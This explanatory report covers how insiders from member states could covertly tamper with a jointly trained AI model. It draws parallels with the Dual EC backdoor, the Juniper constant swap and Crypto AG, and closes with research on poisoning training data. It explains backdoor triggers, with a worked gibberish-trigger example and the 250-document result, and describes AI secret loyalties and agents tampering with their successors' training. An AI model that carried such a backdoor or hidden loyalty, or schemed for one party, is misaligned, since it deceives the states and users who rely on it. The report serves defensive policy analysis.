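# Covert tampering with a jointly trained AI model by member-state insiders

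## How a shared model is built and where an insider could interfere

A joint model is an AI model that several states fund, staff and oversee together. Seven European countries launched an initiative in December 2026 that may eventually build such models, and researchers have drafted plans for much bigger ones. Any such project brings people from different governments into one training process. One of them could be an insider, here meaning someone with legitimate access to the project's data, code or machines who secretly acts for a member state. That person might plant hidden behaviour in the model or bias its answers towards one government's view. Whether the other members would notice depends a good deal on how models are built.

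### From raw data to a released model

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Given the words "The capital of France is", the program uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). If the weights are good, "Paris" gets by far the highest probability. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have hundreds of billions of weights or even trillions, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of secret changes to AI models for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

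Staff first gather text from websites, books and public code repositories and buy more from vendors. In a joint project, the member states would presumably also contribute collections such as parliamentary records or a public broadcaster's archives. Filtering programs then remove spam, duplicates and anything that looks malicious. Trillions of tokens remain, far more than any staff could read. The collectors, the vendors and the engineers who write the filters all have access at this stage, as do strangers in the case of the public web. One person could slip altered documents into a collection. This is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something its builders did not intend. The person could instead weaken the filter by swapping it for a less accurate one or sabotaging its development.

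An outsider who poisons the public web cannot be sure that a planted page will survive the filter or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call such attempts "spray and pray". An insider who knows how the filter works has to guess much less.

Next comes pretraining, in which the model learns from that whole body of text. The weights begin as random numbers. The training program feeds in a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the words that actually follow, and computes a single number for how wrong they were, the loss. Then it nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is:

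new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

The slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. With a weight of 0.500, a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.001, the new weight is 0.498. Real projects use refinements of this rule and apply them to all the weights at once, repeatedly, for weeks or months on thousands of chips. During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments. If a machine fails, for instance, the team can return to the copy from step 100,000.

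Fewer people work on this stage, but they have deep access. They write the training code, set the mix and order of the data, and run the data centre. One of them could substitute an unapproved batch of data or introduce a bug that slows training. They could also edit the weights by hand, but these edits can be easy to notice. Setting weights to zero leaves conspicuous zeros in the file, and adding random noise causes a jump in the loss that someone can spot by comparing it with the values logged at earlier checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne therefore give direct edits lower priority than a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real model's file with it.

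The usual protection against a swap is a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. If every delegation writes down the hash of a checkpoint on Friday and the file gives a different hash on Monday, someone altered or replaced it over the weekend. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since Friday, so it would not reveal tampering that took place on Thursday. The method is of little use during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed fingerprint to check against.

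A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow rules. In post-training, staff teach it to do both by showing it selected example answers, collecting human ratings of its replies, and rewarding it for completing tasks. The data for this stage come mostly from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access. Banerjee and Aarne think these data probably also get less scrutiny than web text, since companies expect poisoned data from the internet and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. This is a guess, but a plausible one. The people with access are the post-training team, the contractors who rate answers, and whoever writes the instructions for the raters. One person could add examples or change ratings. Rewriting an instruction might have a larger effect, because raters of every nationality would follow it in good faith.

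Some training data now come from other models, which gives insiders a less obvious way to interfere. If a compromised model generates training data for its successor, it can pass on what someone planted in it.

Testers then question the model and compare the results with what the project agreed to build. A tester could tell a colleague in advance which tests are coming, or leave out an awkward result. After approval, operators copy the final checkpoint onto the servers that answer users. One person could substitute another file between approval and release, or alter the standing instructions that the servers place before every user's question. Hashes are most useful at this point because the weights have stopped changing. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each release and an independent check that the released model matches the approved checkpoint.

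### Why nobody can read a model line by line

A reviewer who suspects tampering in an ordinary program can read its source code. If someone has added an instruction to skip the password check for one user, that instruction is in a specific place, and a careful reader can find it, though not always easily.

A model contains no such line. Each application of the training rule can move a huge number of weights by a tiny amount, so one document's contribution is spread across the whole list and mixed with those of millions of others. A weight of 0.0173 has no meaning by itself. The reviewer can and should still read the training code, but that code may be identical for an honest model and a poisoned one, because the difference lay in the data. Banerjee and Aarne similarly note that security tools can flag a changed line of software, whereas poisoned data becomes learned behaviour.

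Researchers can study a model's weights and its internal activity as it runs, and these methods can often find hidden behaviour that questioning from outside misses. But researchers cannot yet use them to list everything a frontier model will do. A member state that receives the joint model's complete weights can therefore run and probe the model, but it cannot check all of the model's behaviour by reading the weights.

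### What counts as tampering

Tampering is a secret, unauthorised change to the data, code, machines or weights that alters what the model does. For example, an engineer might add 300 documents to a collection after the review has closed. The term does not cover open advocacy, such as a delegation arguing for more of its own newspapers in the training data, even if the effect on the model is similar.

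Sabotage makes the model or the project work worse, for example through a hidden bug that wastes a tenth of the computing time or a batch of mathematics solutions with wrong answers marked as right. Banerjee and Aarne consider damage to a model's abilities fairly easy to detect, since standard tests will show it. This is only partly reassuring for a joint project, because honest bad engineering also often produces weak models, and a poor test score can't show which was the cause.

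A subverted model serves someone's hidden interest. One form of subversion is slant, a consistent lean in the model's answers towards one state's or party's view. For example, a model might describe one member's maritime border as settled law and every other member's as disputed. Because the lean shows up whenever anyone asks, evaluators can find it by asking often enough, and Banerjee and Aarne rank it as the least worrying form of subversion. They add, however, that removing a slant is much harder than finding it, and that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Among states with a real border dispute, that disagreement could be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of removal.

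A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, called its trigger, is met. For example, a coding assistant might write sound software unless a file mentions a certain ministry, in which case it leaves a security hole. Testers who never include the trigger won't see the hidden behaviour. Backdoors are already feasible, and in one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 documents were enough to plant one.

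A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, state or organisation, known as the principal. It needs no trigger. A model with such a loyalty might help all the members prepare for trade talks while nudging each of them, in whatever way suited the occasion, towards terms that favour one member. An insider could plant it by the same method as a backdoor. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the result depends on how capable the model is, so the same poisoned data that gives today's model a crude bias might give a later one the ability to plan on the principal's behalf and avoid detection. Researchers have so far trained only narrow versions of such loyalties, in experiments.

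### Joint projects, launched and proposed

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. According to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the initiative pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory.

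The Lebanese news site Libnanews describes a design with two parts. The states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal form for shared public facilities. It will pool their computing capacity, and other states may join. The consortium will be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit company that will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

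The French presidency values the resources for the opening phase at more than €1 billion, including €800 million from private partners over five years. According to the Polish newspaper Super Express, in *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, the private share comes from AMD, the American chip maker, and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of a German retail group, and includes computing power and engineering help. It is unknown how much cash the laboratory will receive.

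The states' own contribution is less firm. They are studying whether to provide 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. They have not said which sites would supply the hours or how they would share them out. Libnanews points out that the offer's value depends partly on whether enough processors can work together for the most demanding experiments.

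EFAI's stated aims go beyond chatbots to models of the physical world (which predict, for example, how a scene will change after an action), new training methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint laboratory for frontier models, meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers and due to start operating in the second quarter of 2027. Before then the founders have to choose a director, set up both legal bodies and reserve the computing time. They also have not settled the licences for results, models and weights. So it is still unclear whether EFAI will ever train one large model that all seven governments rely on.

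There is no reason to suspect any EFAI member. EFAI is relevant because its plan is typical of a joint project, with researchers in a shared laboratory, machines at public sites and engineers from a supplier. The researchers and engineers would all have a legitimate reason to be near the work.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a far more ambitious scheme that exists only as a proposal. The note is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The project would develop artificial general intelligence, which the note defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. It would be modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation for communications satellites. Nine countries would found it: the United States, the United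 Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their place in the chip supply chain.

Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, including the release of weights, the deployment of models, and the basic rules for how the model should behave, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without the consent of two thirds of the founders.

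Forethought designed the switches and the divided weights mainly to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. Tight security would address theft by outsiders. An insider who alters training data can bypass both protections, because the switches only stop machines and the encryption secures whatever model training has produced, including a compromised one. The voting rules might also give a member a motive, since one that loses the vote on how the model should behave could try to get its way by altering the data. Forethought concedes that information security could be harder than in a purely American project because more actors would be involved.

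### A member state's insider and an ordinary spy

To place a spy in a private AI company, a foreign intelligence service has to get someone hired under false pretences or recruit an existing employee. Either way, the spy has to hide a relationship with that service, and security officers know to look for it. A member state's insider may not need to hide their ties to their government, because a treaty or contract gave them their place on the project. Regular calls to a ministry at home, which would raise suspicion in a company, may be part of the job.

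Colleagues who check one another's work may also share an employer. Three engineers on loan from the same national laboratory formally count as three reviewers, but all three may depend on the same superior for their next post.

A joint project would also find it harder than a company to remove someone it suspects. A company can cancel an engineer's badge the same day it stops trusting them. If a joint project does this to an expert whom a government sent, it in effect accuses that government, which pays part of the budget, may host some of the machines and has a vote on what happens next. Evidence that would satisfy a company's personnel department might not convince the project's governing board. The threat of prosecution is also weaker, because the suspect can go home to the state that gave the orders. Even in the United States, Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the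 main computer-crime statute covers an authorised employee who subverts a model.

### Which attackers analysts expect

Banerjee and Aarne judge that states are the most likely to attempt this sort of attack. States have the motive, the money and a record of operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. The prospect of exposure restrains them, because exposure damages diplomatic relations and may bring retaliation.

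In this assessment, staff are moderately likely to attempt an attack. Severe legal penalties deter them, but those who do try have a better chance of succeeding because they know the systems and where monitoring is weak. Executives are a particular concern because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as business, and influence the internal reviews meant to catch them. Junior researchers lack that power, but they handle the data and weights every day and attract less notice. Terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, since they would mostly be limited to poisoning public data. Ordinary criminals are unlikely to try, because stealing a model or holding a company to ransom pays better.

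These are the judgements of two analysts who had American companies and foreign adversaries in mind, not a count of incidents. A joint project mostly makes the risks worse. Banerjee and Aarne note that the categories of state and staff overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. In a joint project that overlap is the main case, and one person can have both a state's resources and an engineer's access. The counterpart of the dangerous executive would be a site director or deputy head nominated by a member state. Fear of exposure, the main restraint on states, is also weaker if the other members cannot tell tampering from an honest mistake.

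Some of the dangers depend on more capable models. Banerjee and Aarne regard fully fledged secret loyalties as the gravest long-term threat, but think that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for a principal. They say much the same of AI agents that might tamper with the training of their successors for their own ends. They expect models to gain the missing abilities in the near future. They also doubt that states would bother to sabotage AI training at present, but expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons. Slant and simple backdoors don't require more capable models, so a member state's insider could attempt either now.

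## Dual_EC_DRBG and Crypto AG: states that rigged technology others trusted

Long before anyone proposed a joint AI model, states tampered with technology that other governments trusted. Two well-documented cases involve cryptographic backdoors, which are secret shortcuts that let their owner read protected messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, supplied a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), which became part of an American and an international standard. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. Dual EC is the closer parallel to a joint model, because experts from several countries could study the full design before they adopted it. Crypto AG's customers were in the position of a project that buys sealed equipment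 from a supplier.

### How Dual EC worked

Encryption needs random numbers. A browser and a bank's server, for instance, must agree on a key that nobody else can guess. Each gets its random numbers from a program that turns a small amount of true randomness into a long supply of random-looking numbers. The program keeps a number, called the state, and calculates everything from it, so anyone who learns the state can calculate all the later output. Some of that output is public, because the two computers also send each other random numbers unencrypted when they open a connection. For the encryption to be secure, nobody must be able to work out the state from these public numbers.

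Dual EC does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation. There is a rule for adding two of these points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ. A computer can do this quickly even when s has more than 70 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from Q and sQ.

The standard fixed two points, P and Q, for all users. From a state s, the generator calculates two things:

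output = x-coordinate of sQ, minus its first 16 bits

next state = x-coordinate of sP

Now suppose someone knows a number d such that P = dQ. Such a number always exists for these curves, though it is normally impossible to find. This person sees an output and recovers the point it came from, R = sQ. (The curve's equation gives y once x is known, apart from a plus or minus sign that makes no difference here.) Then they multiply by d:

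dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the next state, which the person can find without learning s. For example, if d were 5 and s were 7, R would be 7Q, and multiplying R by 5 would give 35Q. Since P is 5Q, that is the same point as 7P.

The attacker can recover the 16 missing bits by trying all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. About half match no point on the curve, which leaves some 33,000 candidates for the next state. The attacker calculates what each candidate would produce next and compares it with the actual next output. Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson reported in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, the slides of a 2007 talk, that 32 bytes of output, two more than the generator produces in one step, were enough to identify the state in every experiment.

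Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe a later experiment in which they and seven colleagues tested whether this would work against real software that used TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. They did not know the real d, so they replaced the standard's points with their own in four software libraries. On a cluster of 16 processors, they needed less than three seconds to break a connection made with one version of BSAFE, a library sold by the American company RSA Security. Another version took about an hour, and the hardest case in Microsoft's library took about three hours. The times differed mainly because each library revealed a different amount of random output. In the fourth library, OpenSSL, a bug made the Dual EC option fail every time, so probably nobody had ever used it, and the researchers had to fix the bug before they could attack it.

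### How it became a standard

In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was well into drafting a standard for random-number generators that did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on the draft, 19 approved it, and only the United States objected to the whole document. The United States attached a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC, including the points P and Q, and two years later ISO published a standard that included Dual EC. The NSA privately called its work on the international group "a challenge in finesse", according to a New York Times report that Bernstein and colleagues quote.

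The American standards agency, NIST, prepared its own version in parallel. Both named authors worked for NIST, and the published documents did not mention the NSA as the source of Dual EC. One of them, John Kelsey, admitted in the notes to an internal draft that he was "really blowing smoke here" about the generator's security, and asked for help from outside experts or "one of the NSA guys".

In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. Such a key is what someone would need to use the backdoor. A safer way to choose Q was to put a public phrase through a hash function and use the result as the point's x-coordinate. Nobody would then know d, and anyone could repeat the calculation. Johnson said that the NSA had "kyboshed" a safer method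 and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Ten years later Kelsey wrote that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

In January 2005 two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom described the backdoor in a patent application, along with ways to avoid it. Kelsey later said that Ferguson had reported the problem to the American committee working on the standard in 2005. The NSA responded that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices that used them to be eligible for certification. NIST added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points but advised against it. Its rules also denied certification to any product that used points other than the NSA's.

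In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that Dual EC's output was measurably biased, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his attack in May. The obvious fix, releasing far fewer bits at each step, would also have closed the backdoor, which nobody had yet publicly pointed out. NIST published the standard in June without fixing the bias. In July Certicom's international patent application appeared online, but its clear description of the backdoor went almost unnoticed for seven years.

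The first edition let users mix extra input, such as the time of day, into the state, which often prevented the attack. A revision in March 2007 added one more update of the state after each request, and this made the attack work again. NIST's stated purpose was to protect earlier output if somebody stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have done this without helping an attacker.

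When Shumow and Ferguson gave their talk that August, they said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and didn't know whether the designer knew d. That November, the security expert Bruce Schneier brought the warning to a much wider audience with *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, in which he wrote that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST kept the algorithm and answered him by letter: "We have no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers.

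Dual EC stayed in use after this, although most cryptographers assumed it was finished, since it was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives. On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Researchers then checked NIST's list of certified products and found Dual EC in dozens of commercial libraries, including BSAFE, where it was the default.

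NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC that month and reopened the standard for public comment. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (Cryptography Engineering, 2013) notes that RSA Security warned developers not to use its own default setting. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the preferred or default generator in BSAFE. NIST also reviewed its own role, which Kelsey described publicly that December and again the following May, the second time to a committee that advises NIST. He confirmed that the NSA had provided the design. The damage to trust lasted, and ISO delegates later rejected two NSA-designed ciphers.

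### What is proved about Dual EC and what is inferred

The mathematics proves that d exists and that anyone who has it can predict the generator's output. NIST's records and Kelsey's statements show that the NSA supplied P and Q, and Johnson's email shows that the agency opposed a safer way of choosing Q. But neither d nor any message that the NSA decrypted with it has become public.

The claim that the NSA kept d is therefore an inference, though a strong one. Bernstein and colleagues think the available documents "strongly suggest" a deliberate attack on several fronts, from the design to the payment. A companion website, Project Bullrun, is worded more cautiously and calls it only "possible" that Dual EC was part of such an attack.

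Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive branch until 2011, defended the agency in a talk in May 2014. He said that it had wanted Dual EC for its own use, had expected nobody else to choose anything so ugly and slow, and had been happy for other users to pick their own points. This is hard to reconcile with the certification rule and even harder to reconcile with the RSA contract. George also said that nobody had generated their own parameters and shown that the attack worked in real life, but Bernstein and colleagues had posted such a demonstration the month before.

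Even if the NSA was innocent, it could hardly have cleared itself by then, because nobody can prove that they do not know a number or that they destroyed the only copy. The matter needed to be settled before adoption, by choosing Q in a way that everyone could check. A joint AI project also has to pick arbitrary numbers, such as the random weights with which pretraining begins. It could calculate them from a seed to which every member contributes, so that nobody has to trust any single member to choose them.

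### The replaced constant in Juniper's firewalls

Whoever holds a backdoor may also lose it to someone else. This seems to have happened, or nearly happened, with firewalls sold by the American company Juniper Networks. In October 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. These devices also run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links between, for example, two offices of the same ministry.

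After the Snowden reports, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS was protected because it used Juniper's own Q and passed Dual EC's output through a second generator before using it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software for *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018) and found that neither protection could be relied on. A home-made Q is safe only if nobody knows its d, and Juniper has never explained how it chose Q. The second generator never ran in the default configuration. It was supposed to run in a loop, but an earlier step set the loop's counter past its limit, so the software skipped the loop and output the raw Dual EC data. The 2008 release also lengthened the random numbers that the firewall sent unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an eavesdropper all the output the attack requires.

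As far as outsiders know, Juniper's own engineers made these changes. Checkoway and colleagues could not tell from the software whether the combination was accidental or deliberate, and Juniper has declined to say.

Before the releases of August and September 2012, an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. The only other change was to the expected answer in a self-test, so that the test would still pass. From then on, whoever knew the d for the new Q could decrypt VPN traffic. If anyone had held the d for the old Q, they no longer could. Juniper found the unauthorised code in an internal review and announced it on 17 December 2015, more than three years later. It has not publicly identified the intruder.

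Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack worked. They bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q whose d they knew, and set up three kinds of VPN connection. They decrypted each connection using only a recording of it. The firewall's output looked equally random with either Q, so no test of the output could have revealed the swap. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS without noticing that the second generator never ran. Checking a hash would not have helped customers either, because the false constant was in Juniper's official releases and their copies would have matched the company's own hash.

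Juniper's first repair was to put the old Q back. It promised to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

It remains unknown whether the original arrangement was a backdoor built for anyone, because nobody has shown that a person held Juniper's first d. But the insecure machinery was already in place, and the intruder only had to replace one number to use it. A member state that planted a backdoor in a joint model would run a similar risk. An outsider who learned the trigger, or another insider who could change it, might use the backdoor against that state.

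### Crypto AG's weak machines

The Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin founded Crypto AG, which made cipher machines in Switzerland from the 1950s. He had an informal understanding with American intelligence from early on. The National Security Archive, an American research institute, refers to a "handshake deal" between him and the codebreaker William Friedman. The CIA and the BND later bought the company jointly and in secret. Crypto Museum dates the sale to 4 June 1970 and says half of the shares changed hands eight days later. The agencies first called the operation Thesaurus and later Rubicon, while the company's code name was Minerva.

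The best official account is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that supervises the intelligence services. It distinguishes sound machines from those it calls "weak", whose encryption an intelligence service could break with a realistic amount of effort. The delegation believes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities.

A weak machine still scrambled every message, and its output looked as meaningless to its owner as a good machine's, but a codebreaker could read it with less work. As an invented example, suppose a machine has 2⁸⁰ possible keys and a computer can try a million a second. Trying them all would take about 38 billion years. If the machine's designers know of a hidden regularity that rules out all but 2⁴⁰ keys, the same computer can try those in less than two weeks. A customer who counts the settings in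 the manual will still get 2⁸⁰.

More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's equipment, according to DW and others. Customers included Iran, the military governments of Latin America, the rivals India and Pakistan, and the Vatican, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Daily Herald. The CIA and the BND received millions of dollars in profits from the sales. In the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed came from these machines, according to the CIA history that Daily Sabah (2020) cites.

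The GPDel believed that Switzerland escaped partly because its officials could check the security of the machines they bought or even influence their design. They could do this only with suppliers that developed and built their products in Switzerland, so the delegation concluded that the Swiss government could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers. A joint project cannot use that advice, because every supplier is foreign to most of its members. But the reason behind it still applies, which is that access to the design protected the Swiss better than inspecting a finished machine would have.

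### The investigations in Switzerland

Inspection of a finished machine had already failed. In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police, correctly in substance, that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export.

The police asked the army's signals office to investigate, and in April 1979 the office recommended getting a suspect machine from abroad. In March 1980, with the search for a cooperative foreign government still under way, the head of the police decided not to open a formal investigation for the time being. The signals office did not obtain a suitable machine until 1982, from a neighbouring state. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor conclusively refute the accusation. It had found one discrepancy, between the machine's circuits and their description in the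 user manual, so it could not rule out manipulation. The surviving files do not show that the police acted on this result.

The suspicion resurfaced through Hans Bühler, a sales engineer at Crypto AG. Iran arrested him in 1992 on accusations of spying and held him for nine months. He came home in January 1993, and the Swiss police questioned him that month. Crypto AG ended his employment in the spring, and journalists took up his story. Between March and November 1994 the police interviewed him again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two of them could report alleged manipulation of machines. The others had heard rumours but knew nothing specific. The police gave up without establishing who owned the firm.

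From autumn 1993, the Swiss foreign intelligence service had reliable information that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines, but it told neither the police nor the politicians. It began to collect technical details and customer lists so that it could read the weak machines' traffic itself, and later secured this access with the consent of the American services. The GPDel found that no defence minister before the one in office in 2020 had learned of the operation.

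If one member of a joint project came under suspicion, its delegates might honestly deny any tampering, and its national police might investigate in good faith and find nothing, even though one of its intelligence services knew that the tampering had happened.

The BND withdrew from the company at the end of 1993, and the CIA carried on without it. Crypto AG existed until 2018.

### The leak and the parliamentary inquiry

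In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television published the story together. The Post's *How the CIA used Crypto AG encryption devices to spy on countries* (2020) and its partners' reports relied on a leaked 96-page CIA history and an oral history by German intelligence officers. Gizmodo dates the CIA history to 2004 and the oral history to 2008, and notes that the journalists never explained how they obtained them.

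The main claim was not new to specialists. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, wrote that it "isn't really news" and that the documents were the new part. The CIA declined to comment. Swissinfo reported that Bernd Schmidbauer, a former minister in the German chancellery, confirmed the operation in full. The governments whose messages the two services had read said almost nothing because, according to Swissinfo, any comment would have admitted their own negligence.

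The GPDel opened its inquiry on 13 February and heard 32 current and former officials. Its members obtained the CIA history from the Swiss intelligence service and, after receiving further information from the service, had no doubt that the document was authentic. They found mistakes in it, mostly about Switzerland, and attributed these to American writers who did not know the country well. Much of their other evidence came from old files that the intelligence service had kept in a converted military bunker. The delegation said it was lucky that these files had survived, because the Swiss services had destroyed other records over the years, some unlawfully.

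In its report, published that November, the delegation found that Switzerland shared responsibility for the company's activities because its own intelligence service had worked with the Americans by mutual agreement. The delegation considered the cooperation legal but objected that intelligence officials had kept such a politically important matter from their ministers.

### Who had to know, and how the truth came out

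Rigging Dual EC required very few conspirators. In principle, one person could have chosen Q and kept d. The NIST staff who wrote the standard, the delegates at ISO and the programmers who put the generator into products could all have done honest work, and most probably did. The public record doesn't settle what RSA's managers understood about the contract. An insider who poisoned the data in a joint project would be in much the same position, since the colleagues who train, test and release the model would not need to know about it.

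The Crypto AG operation needed more people than Dual EC did, and for much longer. Somebody had to own the shares, run the company, design the weak machines and decide which customers would get them. Most of the staff apparently had no idea, but an operation that depends on engineers creates witnesses among them, and one went to the police only seven years after the purchase. He did not stop the operation. The Certicom researchers and Ferguson, who had worked out the weakness in Dual EC before it became an American standard, did not stop its adoption either.

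Suspicion of Dual EC became widely known in 2007, and documents strongly supported it six years later. With Crypto AG, 43 years passed between the engineer's visit to the police and the leak. Dual EC took less time partly because anyone could read the standard, whereas the Swiss signals office had to wait until 1982 to get a Crypto AG machine. Publication let people prove that the standard had a weakness, but not who was using it.

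In both cases, the decisive evidence about intent came from the intelligence services' own leaked papers, and no investigator could have ordered or predicted those leaks. Technical study of Dual EC did not settle who knew d, and study of the cipher machine ended in a report that left every possibility open. Juniper is the exception, since the company found the altered constant by reviewing its own code, but that review did not publicly establish who had made the change.

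## Planting a backdoor through training data

Someone can plant a backdoor in a language model by adding a few hundred text files to its training data, without touching the code or the weights. Several research groups have planted such backdoors in their own models. Their results give a rough idea of how much text an insider would need, though only for models much smaller than a frontier model.

### How a model learns a trigger

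Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in its data, including any text an insider has planted. Suppose someone adds documents that begin as normal prose, contain the invented word "velmatrix", and then turn into random characters. The model learns from the normal prose as it would from any other text, but after "velmatrix" it can lower its loss only by predicting random characters. If it sees this pattern often enough, it will produce gibberish whenever a user types the word.

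The model's other answers stay normal because it still learns from the clean documents how to continue ordinary text sensibly. Those documents never contain "velmatrix", so nothing in them contradicts what the model learned about that word.

This also suggests why the size of the collection might matter less than one would think. A predictor that simply counted would work out:

chance of gibberish after the trigger = times gibberish followed it ÷ times it appeared

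With 250 planted documents, that is 250 ÷ 250, or 100 per cent, whether the collection holds a million other documents or a billion. But a real model doesn't keep a table of counts, and it may fail to learn something so rare. The formula doesn't give the number of documents needed, so researchers had to find it by training models.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reported the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents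 into this text at random places. For the two smallest models, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

As in the example above, the backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. To test this, the team gave each model the openings of unfamiliar documents, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 100 means, roughly, that each token is as hard to guess as a draw from 100 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

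| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | With 100 documents | With 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | failed | rise above 200 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | failed | rise above 200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | failed | rise above 200 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | failed | rise above 200 |

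(The two middle shares are calculated from the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens.) The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The backdoor also took hold after the models had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, typically 0.1 per cent. For the 13-billion model that would mean 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length. Larger models would need even more, which would have given them some protection. If the number stays near 250, a bigger collection makes the attack no harder and gives the attacker more places to hide the text. An insider could fit 250 documents in an email attachment, but getting 155,000 into a joint collection would require control of a whole source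 or of a program that rewrites files in bulk.

Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different behaviour. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the poisoned share varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, a poisoned Pythia scored within about one percentage point of the clean one, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

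The result has limits. Gibberish is harmless compared with what a member state would want, and probably easier to teach, because the model only has to break down. Thirteen billion parameters is also far fewer than the hundreds of billions in a frontier model. And the main experiments stopped at the end of pretraining, so they don't show whether the backdoor would survive the post-training of a real product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the finding makes tampering with a data pipeline more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to smuggle out data.

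### Teaching an agent to run a command

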